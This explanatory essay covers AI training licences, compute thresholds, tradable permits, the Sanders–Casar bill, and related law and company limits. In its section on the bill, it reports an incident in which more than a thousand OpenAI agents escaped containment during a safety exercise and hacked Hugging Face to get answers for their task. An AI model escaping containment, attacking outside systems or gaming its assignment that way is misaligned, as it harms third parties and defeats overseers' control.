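Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days, and one of 100 chips in about four months. The register would therefore have to rely heavily on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. These methods should work better for new chips, which inspectors could follow from the factory, than for the millions companies have already bought.

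### Tradable compute permits

A government could instead cap the total compute that developers use and let them trade shares of it. The World Economic Forum published a version of this idea in February 2026. The United States has used a similar system since the 1990s to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants.

Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute a year for training, and the government issues 80 permits to each. The first could easily manage with 60 units by dropping some experiments. The second would lose a valuable product if it used fewer than 100. If the second buys 20 permits from the first, total use still falls from 200 units to 160, and the cut costs the industry less than if each developer had given up 20 units.

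A government could cap total compute, set a threshold for each training run, or do both. A cap doesn't limit the size of any one model, so the richest developer could buy most of the permits and train a model far larger than any before it. A threshold lets developers train as many models as they like below it, so total compute could keep growing. Someone worried about electricity use would probably prefer the cap, but the threshold matters more for someone worried about one very dangerous model.

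Permits can become hard to withdraw once companies have paid for them. Congress addressed this in the sulphur dioxide programme by stating in law that an allowance is not a property right and that the government may limit or end it. Without a similar clause, a compute law could give developers the kind of claim that Quebec's licence holders are now making. If the government auctioned the permits, it would also come to depend on the income.

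### The Sanders–Casar bill

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, bans AI based on its abilities. It covers AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match people across such a range.

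The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would restrict training directly. Once it ended, the effect on training would depend on the department's rules, because the approval Cappelletti describes is for deployment.

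A developer can count operations before it starts a training run, but it can't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability, but they chose to limit compute for this reason. The bill's prison terms make its definition especially risky for developers. Today's best models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks already, so a court would have to decide how broad the range must be to meet the definition.

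Sanders's announcement cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

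### Better methods make thresholds outdated

A fixed threshold allows more capable models every year, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed to reach a given ability fall to a third each year. If a model needs C0 operations today, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C0 ÷ 3^t

At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 a little over four years from now. Someone could then train it in a week on 16 chips without asking anyone's permission.

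Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he argued California's threshold can miss capable models, and that because of reliance on it, the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

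*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that McCandlish's figure includes the training that follows the first, most expensive stage. The post calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to matter. Another user replied that the figure covers only most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have used more. The draft treaty's ceiling is also a hundredth of California's threshold, which leaves more room for error.

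The usual reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency this power and have the companies that look after the chips report how much computing the chips do. Under the 2025 draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the agreement of both the United States and China.

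Lowering the threshold works for a while, but each reduction brings more harmless projects under the licence. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving, which is their main reason for restricting research. An American agency would also need clear instructions from Congress about when to lower the threshold, because the courts struck down the first federal ban on hot oil for leaving too much to the president.

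### Compute spent after the first stage of training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. A finished model can also produce better answers if it reasons for longer, which uses more compute for each question.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that laws on frontier AI largely assume that bigger pretraining runs produce more capable models, even though companies have turned to other methods. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement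 learning.

A licence can cover reinforcement learning by counting it towards the threshold. The draft treaty does this, and its separate limit for existing models stops a developer from training an old model much further. Reasoning time is harder to cover because it isn't training. Inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre that serves millions of ordinary users from one that runs the same model on a dangerous problem.

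Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slower cables, since training a model needs much faster links between chips than running one does. This would help prevent secret training but do little about a model that is dangerous as soon as it runs. They accept that controls on running models would be more invasive, and argue that governments should act before anyone trains a model that needs them. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not clearly need such controls, but models have improved a great deal since.

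### Capture and abuse of a licensing body

An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to protect established companies or punish critics. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones, and the experts an agency needs mostly work in the industry. In Texas, oil producers were the main supporters of production limits that raised prices for consumers.

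Anthropic's preference for a lower threshold is some evidence against the suspicion that developers want regulation only to hold back competitors. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold could subject more of Anthropic's models to regulation than theirs.

The risk that a government would abuse licensing for political ends is harder to dismiss. If the Trump administration could have refused Anthropic a licence to train models, it would have had much more power over the company in their dispute about military use of its models.

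A law can reduce this risk by setting objective criteria in advance, as Norway does for oil licences, and by giving officials a deadline and developers a right to appeal to a court. A flat ban above a threshold also leaves officials less room for favouritism than deciding each application separately, although exceptions allow some favouritism again.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central registers of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it could give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in the world. This reply persuades only readers who think that such AI is close and that licensing would prevent it. A government could keep the surveillance even if licensing failed to stop the technology.

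### Developers in other countries

If only one country required a licence, developers elsewhere could overtake its companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The three-month lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that catching up could now take less time.

American developers could also train abroad. The United States could discourage this through export licences for chips, and a training law could apply to American companies operating in other countries. Neither measure would stop a Chinese developer with its own chips.

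The draft treaty therefore starts with the United States and China and uses access to chips to bring in everyone else. Members could make, buy and run AI chips under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear materials. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the others could escalate from sanctions to disrupting the project, which could start a serious conflict.

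Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency measures. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to pursue international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Passing a domestic law first would give American negotiators something to offer, but it would slow American companies while the talks lasted.

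### Compensation for idle chips and data centres

An American law that stopped chip owners from training large models would probably not require the government to compensate them. The owners would keep the chips and could use them to run existing models, which already brings in most developers' revenue. Under the test American courts usually apply, a partial loss from a general safety rule rarely counts as a taking.

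Owners would have a better case if the government ordered them to leave their chips idle. Even then, they could not easily rely on *Lucas*, the Supreme Court ruling that protects owners who lose all economic use of their land. The Court also wrote in that ruling that owners of other property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, though the Court may have meant only goods for sale.

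A wartime case about gold mines is closer. In 1942 the government ordered most of them to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Company* that the government owed them nothing, partly because it had never taken possession of the mines. A court might be less favourable to a government that kept chips idle for many years in peacetime.

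Chips also lose value while idle, unlike oil in the ground. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a two-year shutdown uses up 40% of that life. The owner of a data centre would lose less, because the land, the building and the grid connection would remain useful.

The government would have to pay for any chips it took. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal programme had taken raisin growers' property by making them hand over part of their crop, which was kept off the market to support prices. The Court noted that limiting how many raisins growers could sell might have had a similar economic effect without being a taking. By the same logic, restricting what chips can be used for would cost the government much less than confiscating them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power of compulsory purchase if it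 needed to concentrate chips in fewer places.

The government may have to compensate owners for installing permanent cameras or stationing inspectors on their property, even if the physical occupation is small. But in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court said the government may generally require access for reasonable inspections as a condition of a permit. A licence therefore has an advantage over a standalone order to admit inspectors.

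### The free-speech argument

Developers could also argue that a training licence violates the right to free speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. American courts have held that computer code can be speech, and the Supreme Court has said that creating and sharing information is speech. A language model results from its developer's choices about what data to train it on and how it should respond. On this view, a government that restricts training restricts the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed.

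The argument is stronger against a licence than against an ordinary regulation, because American courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get official permission before they speak. Film censors, for example, had to decide quickly, and they had to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film.

The government's best answer is that a threshold measured in operations applies regardless of a model's output, so the same threshold would cover a model trained on poetry and one trained on computer viruses. Courts review regulation of conduct less strictly when its purpose is unrelated to expression. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had a legitimate interest in keeping the cards intact. The government might likewise have a legitimate interest in preventing dangerous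 AI, but it would need evidence of the danger and a limit no broader than necessary.

This answer is much weaker for other parts of the draft treaty. A ban on publishing or teaching certain research restricts speech because of its content, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the constitutional status of America's similar rules on nuclear secrets is unresolved. A list of approved training methods falls somewhere in between. A narrow law based on operation counts that left research papers alone would have the best chance in court, but would also become outdated soonest.

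### Limits that companies set for themselves

Developers could limit their own models without any of these laws. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each limit. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since a limit that rises only after a safety test could still delay a model, but the companies would decide what counts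 as passing the test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it still applies if a better method lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, which may put the training run below the compute threshold. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute alone for roughly this reason.

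Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the exchange of data but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these examples from his reply:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
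|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss (their error in predicting text), but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but still scores below both o1 and o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could change the measured loss by altering their training data or the format of the test. If they could not lower the loss any further, he expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

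Companies can adopt limits like these much faster than Congress can pass a law. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). But no regulator can penalise Anthropic for abandoning these commitments, and they don't bind its competitors.

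A joint limit also carries a legal risk. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, as Texas oil companies feared in 1927. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal has each developer adopt the common limits individually, which might reduce the risk. Congress could remove the risk by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by making the limits compulsory.
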